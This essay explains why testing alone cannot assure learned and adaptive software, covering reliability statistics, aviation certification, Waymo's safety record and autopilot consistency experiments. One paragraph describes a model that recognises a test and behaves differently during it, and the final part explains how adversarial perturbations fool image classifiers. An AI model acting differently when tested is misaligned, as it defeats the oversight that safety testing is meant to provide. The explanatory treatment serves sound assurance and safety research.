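# Why testing alone cannot assure adaptive and learned software, and what theories of behaviour add

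## What assurance is, and what a theory of behaviour adds to tests

In engineering, assurance means justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use, reached before anyone relies on it. Makers of aircraft, railway signals and medical devices must provide it for their software, usually to a regulator, using tests, mathematical analysis and records of how engineers designed the product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, defines safety assurance in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* as all the activities and documents that help to justify the judgement that the risks are acceptable.

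These methods were developed for software that people write line by line and then leave unchanged. They are poorly suited to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data and then stays fixed, and to adaptive systems, which keep changing their behaviour while in use. Engineers can run a very large number of tests on either kind and still have weak grounds for predicting what it will do in untested situations. One long-standing answer is that better grounds must come from a theory, meaning an account of the system from which its untested behaviour follows.

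### Claims, specifications and tests

An assurance argument begins with a claim. The most general form, from *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), is that within its defined scope the system will do what its makers intend, at acceptable risk, for its whole life. Engineers call the structured argument for such a claim and its supporting evidence an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim is about safety. The defined scope corresponds to the operational domain, which is the set of conditions the makers intend the system for. For a self-driving car, it covers types of road, a range of speeds, weather, time of day and local traffic rules.

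A specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. A speed limit takes one line, but other requirements are much harder to specify. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) imagine an employer who wants to replace a cleaner with a robot. Should the specification list movements of the broom, kinds of dirt, or the look of the finished floor? What should the robot do about small objects in its way, or the risk of breaking something?

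Verification asks whether a system meets its specification, and validation asks whether it serves the purpose people had in mind. A system can pass verification and fail validation. Harel and his co-authors describe a valet-parking robot and ask whether it would notice a pet asleep under a parked car. If nobody thought to mention pets in the specification, the robot could satisfy all of it and still run over the animal.

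Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and judging the results. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, divides testing into a generator that supplies test cases and an "oracle", either a program or a human expert, that compares each result with the property being tested. One failed test refutes a claim such as "the system never enters an unsafe state", but successful tests prove it only if they cover every possible case. This is feasible only for very simple devices, such as circuits without memory that accept a finite set of inputs. Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning about a model of the system and can therefore cover all permitted inputs at once, provided that the model is faithful.

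### The premise of aviation certification

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA by engineers at Honeywell and NASA, explains that the safety requirements used in certification assume engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates, but adaptation makes all three harder.

The study defines an adaptive system as one with active feedback, meaning that it measures its performance against a goal and adjusts its own parameters accordingly. An aircraft controller that retunes itself after damage to a wing fits this definition. A controller that looks up its settings in a table, by airspeed and temperature, also changes its behaviour in flight, but it does not count as adaptive because engineers worked out every entry beforehand.

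Adaptive systems are hard to specify because people want them largely for conditions that the designers did not foresee, so nobody can write down the right response to each condition in advance. Even in a planned test, engineers may not know what output to expect, because the controller's internal state has changed through learning and they cannot observe it directly. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore specify general properties rather than particular outputs. In their example, a flight controller's parameters must stay within ranges that guarantee stability, and its error must shrink towards zero.

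An adaptive controller is harder to predict than a conventional one because its behaviour depends on its history. Engineers can work out a conventional controller's performance, at least to some degree, from the configuration and the flight conditions. For an adaptive controller, they also need to know everything it has learned so far. Two copies that are identical when they leave the factory may respond differently to the same gust a month later.

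Testing cannot fully verify a system with a parameter that can take any value in a continuous range, because the system has infinitely many possible settings. The version tested will also differ from the version in service. According to the FAA roadmap, nobody can qualify each version of such a system separately, so assurance has to address the learning process itself. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of testing is "insuperable unless guided by analysis".

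Learned systems avoid part of this problem because engineers test the same system that flies. In ordinary engineering, however, a designer derives detailed requirements from general ones and can explain how each part of the program serves the aircraft. The roadmap acknowledges that training breaks these links. A network may consist of thousands of numerical weights, and a reviewer cannot trace any of them to a requirement. Engineers can examine a fixed network for as long as they like, but they have no design rationale from which to predict its behaviour. In June 2026, the FAA report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* still recommended developing new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

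### What a law does for two measurements

From here on, a theory of behaviour means a model of the system, the assumptions under which the model holds, the predictions that follow from these for untested cases, and at least one possible observation that would show the theory to be wrong.

A spring illustrates these parts. It stretches by 20 millimetres under a load of 10 newtons (about the weight of a kilogram) and by 40 millimetres under 20 newtons. These two measurements do not determine how far it will stretch under 15 newtons. If *x* is the stretch in millimetres and *F* is the load in newtons, the formula *x* = 2*F* fits both measurements and gives 30 millimetres for the untested load. The formula *x* = 2*F* + 0.4(*F* − 10)(*F* − 20) also fits both, because the extra term is zero at the two measured loads, but it gives 20 millimetres for the untested one. Infinitely many other curves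 pass through the same two points.

The reason to prefer 30 is Hooke's law, by which a spring stretches in proportion to its load. The law supplies the model, and the assumptions are that the metal stays elastic and that the spring has not changed since the measurements. The model predicts the stretch at every load in its range, and a single careful measurement at 15 newtons could refute it.

Knowing the range of loads over which the law holds matters as much as knowing the law. Beyond a certain load the metal deforms permanently. If that happens at 50 newtons, the formula still gives 160 millimetres for a load of 80 newtons, but that figure is unreliable. More measurements between 10 and 20 newtons would not reveal the limit, however many were taken. Finding it takes knowledge of the metal or a test at high enough loads. Overloading also changes the spring's length under a given load, so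 the old measurements no longer describe it. Adaptive software constantly raises this second problem, because its behaviour can change in ordinary use.

The FAA study gives a real example. Engineers trained a neural network to estimate the fuel in an aircraft from sensor readings, using data from a detailed simulation, and then froze it. Its estimates agreed well with the training data and with separate check data, but this did not rule out jumps between the points they had checked. So the engineers analysed the network mathematically and showed that its departures between test points stayed within bounds. With this analysis, as with Hooke's law for the spring, they could use the tested points to draw conclusions about the points in between.

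A theory of behaviour need not describe how a system works inside. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average success, 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding, and a simple curve relating success to bends predicts its results well. Another depends in the same way on fog. For two of the six, no simple pattern links the failures to the road or the weather. An operator could use the first car safely by choosing its routes, but would know little about the last two beyond their average. The first car's curve does not explain why the car fails, but it does give predictions for particular trips, which can be tested and found false.

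### Six systems and the evidence that tests of them can give

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automated verification, has compared what testing can establish about six very different objects. These are his entries, slightly simplified.

| System | Claim under test | Who or what judges the results | Evidence he thinks possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Newton's theory | Measurements checked against the laws | Conclusive and objective |
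| Flight controller | Safety properties | Automated analysis of runs | Conclusive and objective |
| Human population | Response to a vaccine | Experts analysing clinical data | Statistical |
| Image classifier | Correct labels, cat or dog | A person with clear criteria | Perhaps statistical |
| Simulated self-driving cars | Formal properties such as traffic rules | Automated analysis of runs | Perhaps statistical |
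| ChatGPT | Suitable answers to questions | A person with subjective criteria | None that is objective |

Assurance is strongest for the solar system and the flight controller because a mathematical model supports the observations. Investigators can use the model to tell which cases differ in ways that matter, so a modest number of checks can represent all the rest. Statisticians have no detailed model of how each body will respond to the vaccine, but they know how to draw a sample that includes each relevant group in the right proportion.

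The image classifier gets a question mark because there is no agreed way to sample images as one samples a population. Adversarial examples are a further obstacle. These are pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network changes its label. As a result, two test sets that seem equally good can give different scores. Test results for self-driving cars are easy to judge, because a program can check whether a simulated car broke a traffic rule, but Sifakis finds no method for choosing scenarios that cover real traffic. Ten billion simulated miles prove little until someone shows how they correspond to real ones. For the chatbot, nobody can state exactly which answers count as right or say what a representative sample of language would be.

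The comparison is useful, but it oversimplifies both extremes. Two centuries of successful predictions supported Newton's theory, but "conclusive" is a strong word for it, because the orbit of Mercury contradicted it in a way that Einstein's theory accounted for in 1915. Newton's laws still work very well within a range, as Hooke's law does. Likewise, evidence about a flight controller is only as good as the match between the mathematical model and the aircraft. The verdict on ChatGPT depends on the question. Judging whether a reply is tactful takes a person, but a computer can check whether a program ChatGPT wrote runs and returns the right numbers. Sifakis allows for restricted forms of language with exact meanings, and he makes a more careful distinction in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). There he separates "technical" systems, whose correctness a mathematical rule can decide,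 from those whose outputs someone has to interpret, and he counts chess programs and some AI controllers as technical.

### Sampling has a theory too

Even the vaccine trial in the table, which relies on statistics, has a theory of behaviour. Its statisticians assume that people within a group respond with some stable probability and that the trial drew its volunteers fairly from the groups that will receive the vaccine. From those assumptions and the trial data, they predict the response of millions of people who took no part, and later health records can prove them wrong. This includes all four parts of a theory of behaviour. The theory is thin because it covers how the cases were drawn but not what happens inside a body. It also applies only within a range, so if the trial enrolled only young adults, or if the virus changes, the trial no longer supports the prediction.

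Software testers who sample inputs rely on the same sort of theory. They assume that their test inputs follow the operational profile, which is the frequency of each kind of input in real use, and that the system in service will be the one they tested. Stress testers also assume that a system which copes with hard cases will cope with comparable easier ones. Sifakis reports that AI agents do not reliably behave this way, since one that gets through a complicated junction may fail at a simpler one.

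With AI models, the conclusions drawn from tests can depend almost entirely on hidden assumptions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sets out a deliberately naive safety case. The case assumes even odds that a model is misaligned, meaning it would sometimes act maliciously. It also assumes that a misaligned model would do so on any given input with a fixed probability of 1%, independently of every other input. After about a thousand clean tests, the odds of misalignment drop below 1 in 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the fixed probability and the independence are assumptions about how the model behaves, and they fail for a model that can recognise a test and act differently during it.

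Specialists disagree about how strong a theory they need. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider testing insufficient on its own where the stakes call for very high confidence, and they want engineers to understand thoroughly how the critical components work inside. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a similar argument against current AI rules, some of which call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests observe outputs, which in their view cannot establish such a claim. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* sets a less demanding aim. It argues that full verification of general-purpose AI is no longer feasible, and that reliably estimating where a system will succeed or fail is more practical.

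These positions differ largely because they concern different claims. A company that wants to know how often its spam filter errs on this month's mail can rely on a random sample and the little theory that sampling requires. A safety-critical system may have to fail less than about once in 100 million hours of operation, and no feasible amount of testing can show that directly. Anyone claiming such reliability must also draw on knowledge of how the system works, and defend that knowledge as well as the test results.

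## How much a set of passed tests can show

Testing alone cannot establish a very low failure rate, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a system fails each test with the same probability *p*, independently of the other tests. It passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long run of passes is unlikely if *p* is large, so observing one is evidence that *p* is small.

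To set an upper limit on the failure probability *p*, statisticians usually reject any value that would give *n* tests less than a 5% chance of all passing. The borderline value satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

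The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have had less than a one in twenty chance of passing every test. It is not the probability that this system meets the limit. That probability also depends on what engineers knew about the system beforehand.

Modest reliability targets require a feasible number of tests. Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has software that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Because the software acts only then, engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure per demand. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure support a claim of one failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence, and that 46,000 support one in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the Sizewell software after the station had its licence.

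### One failure in a billion hours

Flight-control software in civil aircraft has a much stricter target, about one failure in a billion flight hours. With *n* counted in hours, the 3/*n* rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years for a single copy running day and night, and still 340 years for a thousand copies.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center first asked what a failure probability could mean for software. The meaning is not obvious, because software does not wear out and its answer to a given input is either right or wrong. They argued that the randomness comes from the inputs, which arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order and occasionally trigger a fault.

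If each input has probability *p* of causing a failure, the binomial model gives the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is tiny and *n* is huge, this is almost equal to 1 − exp(−*np*), the exponential formula that engineers use for parts that fail at a constant rate. A program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure over that flight to one in a billion, *p* must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

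That requirement amounts to one failure in ten billion hours, ten times stricter than the target above. Butler and Finelli calculated how long, on average, such a system would run under test before it first failed.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These figures are optimistic. A test that stops at the first failure gives a poor estimate, because a single failure may come early or late by chance. Fault-tolerant flight computers are also so expensive that a manufacturer can rarely afford to test more than ten.

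By the same calculation, testing would work for some systems. The test time depends on how many inputs the system receives during a mission and how quickly engineers can test each one. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same requirement, and one that receives an input a month would need 16 days. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, and its designers can do little to reduce that.

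### Why finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait

Testers normally repair the faults they find, so a program's failures become less frequent before release. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the record of these failures and use it to estimate the failure rate of the latest version. If the curve could be trusted at very low failure rates, a developer might be able to show that the final version has such a rate without testing it for thousands of years.

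Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. The first program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. The logarithms of these rates lie fairly close to a straight line, on which each repair divides the failure rate by about four. If extended, the line reaches the required rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 repairs.

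However, testers can repair a fault only after it causes a failure. According to the fitted line, the 23rd fault would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding that one fault would take about 340,000 years. Finding the last fault in each of the other five programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even for a slower system, with one input a minute and tests running a thousand times faster than real time, the wait would be between 19 and 66 years. All these figures assume that the straight line holds over a range with no data.

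Testing any program tends to expose the most frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves reliability less. In Littlewood's figures for a military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and about 6,400 seconds of running. After 130 failures and 74,000 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds, so nearly twelve times as much testing had increased the estimated time less than fourfold. In a large set of problem reports from IBM, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use.

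Repairs can also introduce new faults. Growth models mostly assume perfect repairs or average over the effects of bad ones, but the last repair to a safety system might have made it worse. Littlewood's cautious answer is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change. The engineer then returns to 3/*n*, with *n* restarting from zero.

### Several versions and a vote

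Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining ordinary components. If three computers vote and each fails independently, the system gives a wrong answer only when at least two fail at once. The obvious equivalent for software is to have separate teams write three versions of a program from the same specification.

Butler and Finelli calculate how reliable a system running three versions of its software would be if the versions failed independently. If each version fails on one execution in a million, two or more fail together on about three executions in a trillion. At one execution a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the same failure rates for the separate versions could produce anything from no system failures to about one every hundred hours.

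An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson contradicted the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Versions of a program written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs because programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Littlewood describes another reason, which applies even if the teams share nothing. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, any two versions would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on a hundredth of the hard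 inputs, or one in 10,000 of all inputs. When one version fails, the input was probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

Engineers cannot avoid this problem by measuring how often versions fail together, because that rate must itself be extremely low. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of three failures in ten billion hours, but the true rate would be over 300 times higher.

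Littlewood accepts that using several versions makes a system more reliable than using one, but it is hard to know by how much in a particular case. The same question now arises for systems in which several AI agents work together or check one another. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the agents' separate failure rates. There is even less reason to expect independent failures from copies of one model than from programs written by separate teams.

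### What a clean record adds to earlier belief

The 3/*n* rule uses only the test results. Engineers usually know a good deal about a system before its first test, and Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge. The assessor states a prior, which is a degree of belief in each possible failure rate before the tests, and then uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the results.

In 1993 Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini found that, for someone who starts with almost no knowledge of a system's failure rate, *t* hours without a failure give only an even chance that the system will survive another *t* hours. This result follows from a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, which makes the chance of surviving a further *s* hours *t*/(*t* + *s*). To be 99% sure that the system will survive the next 1,000 hours, the assessor would first need 99,000 hours without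 a failure.

An assessor with good prior reasons can claim more, but few people could honestly say how their belief is spread over failure rates of one in ten million, one in a hundred million and so on. A later method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less detail. The assessor might state only 90% confidence that the software contains no dangerous fault. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumption about the other 10%.

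In the simplest case, the most pessimistic assumption is that a faulty system fails at a rate just above the target, because that system is hardest to expose. If the target is *r* failures an hour, such a system passes *T* hours of testing with probability exp(−*rT*), while a faultless one always passes. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that the system is faultless by exp(*rT*).

For a target of one failure in 10,000 hours, 50,000 hours of testing without a failure multiplies the odds by about 150, raising odds of 9 to 1 to more than 1,300 to 1. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, even a million hours without a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.001, leaving odds of 9 to 1 almost unchanged. Nearly all the confidence in such a claim therefore has to come from the prior.

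Littlewood finds each source of support for that prior weak by itself. Good development practice is necessary, but there is little evidence of how reliable a given practice makes software, and any such evidence would describe an average rather than the particular product. A mathematical proof may contain an error, or the specification it relies on may not capture what people needed. Expert judgement has a mixed record. Recent airliners have proved as safe as engineers claimed before the aircraft entered service, but equally competent engineers approved the software of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996. At Sizewell B, the experts decided that their combined evidence did not support the original target of one failure in 10,000 demands. They settled for one in 1,000, which a review of the whole plant found to be enough.

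He also describes a design that makes good use of a modest prior. A complex main system has a backup simple enough that engineers might prove it correct. Suppose tests show that the main system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and engineers are 99% sure the backup is perfect. Assume that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. The pair then fails on at most one demand in a million, provided that the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup contains a fault. That assumption is easier to defend than the claim that two imperfect programs fail independently. Testing the pair directly to the same level would take 4.6 million demands without a failure.

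### 271 million driverless miles

Self-driving cars provide the largest public test of these calculations. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. They compared the cars with American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. All distances below are for 95% confidence.

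| What the driving should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row follows from the 3/*n* rule, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving them before release.

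By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%, and a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the September update was the first in which Waymo also gave its results as crashes avoided, 841 of them involving injury.

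The claim about injuries in these cities is now well supported. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58. A fleet that could expect nine such crashes would have only a 2% chance of recording three or fewer, so if the human figure is right, Waymo's true rate is very probably less than a sixth of the human rate. An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

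The human figure is less certain than Waymo's. Police never hear of many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It makes no adjustment for serious crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

The record does not yet show whether the cars reduce deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those causing serious injury and publishes no separate rate. Even if there had been no deaths, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the American average that Kalra and Paddock used. A single death would raise the limit to about 1.7. The distance needed to show some improvement depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. If their death rate is 80% below that average, about 580 million miles would probably be enough, far fewer than the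 11 billion needed to detect a 20% difference.

The results also apply only to the kind of driving that produced them. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The confidence limits also assume that crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, but real records often depart from this. Pan and colleagues studied how often test cars in California dropped out of self-driving mode between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After allowing for this extra variation, the researchers could no longer distinguish an apparent improvement over the two years from chance.

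Finally, Waymo collected these miles in commercial service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show before putting its cars on the road. Waymo describes its record as retrospective validation and bases its decisions about readiness on a separate safety case. The first passengers had to rely on that case because the record did not yet exist.

### Where random testing is enough

Many uses of AI can tolerate a failure rate far higher than one in a billion. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that random testing should be central to conformity assessment, the check that a product must pass before sale in the European Union. The three, from two Austrian research institutions and the certification company TÜV Austria, were responding to a draft of the EU's AI Act that, in their view, required extensive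 documentation but set no measurable level of quality.

Like the aviation regulators, they accept that nobody can work out a large neural network's behaviour from its design. They conclude that testers have to measure its performance on a random sample, which gives a valid estimate however complicated the network is.

They set three conditions. The developer must define the domain of use as a procedure for collecting one random case at a time, precise enough for outside engineers to understand it the same way. For a medical system, this might include the model of X-ray machine and how staff position the patient. The developer must also set minimum performance levels, based on the harm errors could do. The test must then use fresh random cases that nobody involved in the training had any information about.

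The last condition rules out a permanent official test set, because knowledge of its contents would eventually influence training. Nessler and colleagues also argue that representative training data does not guarantee a fair system. Training does not give every example equal influence on the result, so fairness also has to be tested on the finished model.

Under these conditions, the amount of testing required is often reasonable. Supporting a claim that a classifier errs in no more than one case in 200 takes 600 random cases without an error, or a larger sample if some errors occur. Ordinary software can be tested against much stricter limits when a computer judges the results. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, states that 4.61 million tests without a failure are needed to show, with 99% confidence, a failure rate of no more than one in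 a million. His test equipment at a British defence laboratory ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a single core could finish in about four hours. Software that runs continuously and has to be tested in real time would need 4.61 million hours of testing for the corresponding claim, which he considers barely plausible.

Ashmore sees value even in a rough estimate. Safety engineers combine the failure rates of a system's parts to decide which to improve. If they have no figure for the software, they may enter an absurdly low one and so focus on mechanical parts. A justified figure of one in 100 could show that the software needs the attention instead.

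Even in a well-defined domain, random testing measures only an average error rate. A diagnostic system that errs in one case in 1,000 might spread its errors evenly, or it might fail every time on one rare kind of patient. Testers can check for such failures by sampling each group separately, but they have to think of the group first. To show an error rate below one in 1,000 for each of 20 groups, they would need 3,000 cases without an error from every group, or 60,000 in all.

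Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method can measure how a chatbot responds to typical opening questions, but not what a determined user could make it produce, because that user searches for failures rather than sampling at random. They intend the method mainly for learned systems that stay fixed, and hold that no assessment of any kind can establish in advance how an adaptive system will later behave. Control engineers would dispute this, because for some adaptive controllers they can prove limits on behaviour that hold however the controller adapts.

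## Why passed tests carry over poorly to learned and adaptive systems

A passed test is evidence of how one version of a system handled one input on one occasion. To conclude anything about other cases, engineers need some idea of what makes the system behave as it does. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide to testing military systems, compares two landmines. One goes off under a certain pressure, and the other combines readings from several kinds of sensor to pick out its target. Testers would measure how often each mine reacts to the wrong target. They know exactly what triggers the pressure mine, so a few measurements are enough to cover a wide range of conditions. They would have to test the multi-sensor mine under many more conditions.

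When testers of ordinary machines and software generalise from passed tests, they rely on assumptions that usually hold well enough to go unstated. For instance, they expect a system that handles a hard case to handle an easier one, and they expect it to treat two nearly identical inputs alike. Learned and adaptive systems often violate these assumptions.

### Passing a hard case and failing an easier one

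An engineer who has shown that a bridge holds twice its intended weight does not need to test lighter loads. If self-driving systems worked the same way, testers could concentrate on the few hardest situations on the road. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do by running eight openly available autopilots in simulation. Four are modular, with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning: Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots that come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. The other four, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, are "end-to-end" AI systems without that division.

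To compare difficulty in the experiment without relying on opinion, Li and colleagues count situation A as harder than situation B if every safe way of driving through A would also be safe in B. They applied this definition to places where a car must give way, such as a junction or a merge. One vehicle approaches on the priority road at the speed limit, and another is stopped on the car's route beyond the point where the roads meet. The car can wait or go. To go safely, it must reach the meeting point before the approaching vehicle and still have room to stop behind the stationary one.

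Suppose the car needs two seconds to reach the meeting point, and the speed limit is 15 metres per second. The approaching vehicle must then start at least 30 metres away. If the car needs 12 metres to stop from the speed it has gained, the stationary vehicle must be at least 12 metres beyond the meeting point. The hardest case in which going is safe has distances of 30 and 12 metres. With 40 and 20 metres, the same manoeuvre works with room to spare, so an autopilot that passed the harder case should pass this one.

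Because the researchers calculate these limits from the car's own braking and acceleration, every test has a safe solution, and a crash is the autopilot's fault. Many other methods of generating difficult tests don't guarantee this. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 simulated accidents from one such method, in which the surrounding vehicles were to blame for 151. A test can also be too easy. If two cars approach a merge at the same speed and can collide only within five metres of it, they miss each other whenever one is more than ten metres closer to it than the other. The tested car would then pass even if it ignored the other car.

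Five of the eight autopilots failed some cases that were easier than ones they had passed.

| Autopilot | Design | Situation | Failures on easier cases, as a share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | Lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Merge | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Lane change | 3.8% |
| MILE | End-to-end | Traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | Merge | 4.2% |
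| LMDrive | End-to-end | Merge | 4.9% |

The other three were no safer, since all eight autopilots sometimes went when they should have waited, in borderline cases where the car could not quite get across in time. Transfuser did so in 71.5% of its tests at junctions with yield signs. LGSVL's autopilot failed at traffic lights from every starting position, however far away the other vehicles were. In lane changes, Autoware, MILE and Transfuser never moved, so they had no passes that a failure in an easier case could contradict.

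The same study examined another assumption that saves a great deal of testing. A car that brakes safely from 30 metres per second passes through 27.5 on the way, so a tester might assume that it also brakes safely when it starts from 27.5. This is true of a car that brakes at a constant rate *b*, because it needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop from speed *v*, whatever it was doing before. Seven of the eight autopilots did not behave consistently in this way. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. For Autoware the difference was 22 metres.

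None of the eight was consistent when accelerating. In one test Carla's autopilot started 11 metres before a junction at 5 metres per second, sped up and crossed safely in front of an approaching vehicle. The researchers then started a new test from a point 2.7 metres into that run, with the same speed and the same position of the approaching vehicle. This time the autopilot accelerated less and the two vehicles collided.

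These results come from open systems in a simulator, and a commercial system may behave more consistently. The results also cast more doubt on some kinds of test than on others. A developer who samples driving at random, in the proportions of real traffic, does not need to infer performance in easy cases from performance in hard ones, because the sample contains both. But random driving reaches rare situations very slowly, so testers use stress tests, and a stress test supports a wider conclusion only if the system behaves consistently.

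Li and colleagues therefore want developers to design that consistency into autopilots. An autopilot that chooses its next step only from the present state of the car and its surroundings would give the same result from any point along a run. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee the link between hard and easy cases in an end-to-end AI system. The same group's *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) reports that the numerical score from the Carla Leaderboard, a benchmark for autopilots, does not separate avoidable accidents from unavoidable ones. The benchmark also missed hazards that the purpose-built hard cases exposed.

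### Inputs that look the same to a person

In one of the simulated merges, LMDrive correctly pulled out ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away. The researchers then added a second vehicle ten metres behind the first. This should have made no difference, because LMDrive's car would still have been clear before either vehicle arrived, but LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting was safe, but nothing in the test with one vehicle indicated that LMDrive would do so.

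Testers normally treat inputs with no relevant differences as equivalent and try only one of each kind. Sifakis points out that the adversarial examples mentioned in the first section undermine this practice, because the original and altered pictures should be interchangeable as test cases.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies committee report, reproduces a well-known example of an image-recognition error. AlexNet, a network from 2012, correctly labels a photograph of a school bus, but labels it an ostrich after a change too faint for people to see. The committee attributes this to the number of values in an image, since tiny changes to very many pixels can add up to a large change overall.

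In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy explain how tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. A simple classifier multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label according to the total. An attacker can change every input value by a tiny amount *ε*, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change raises the total, which therefore rises by *nεm*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so even a minute *ε* can have a large effect.

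If the changes went up or down at random, most would cancel out. With weights of similar size, the total would typically move by only about √*n* × *εm*, which for this image is nearly 400 times less. Deep networks are more complicated than this classifier, but for small changes around a given image they behave enough like it for such attacks to work. This is also why a network can seem very stable to a tester who adds random noise to pictures, even though an attacker can fool it with changes just as small.

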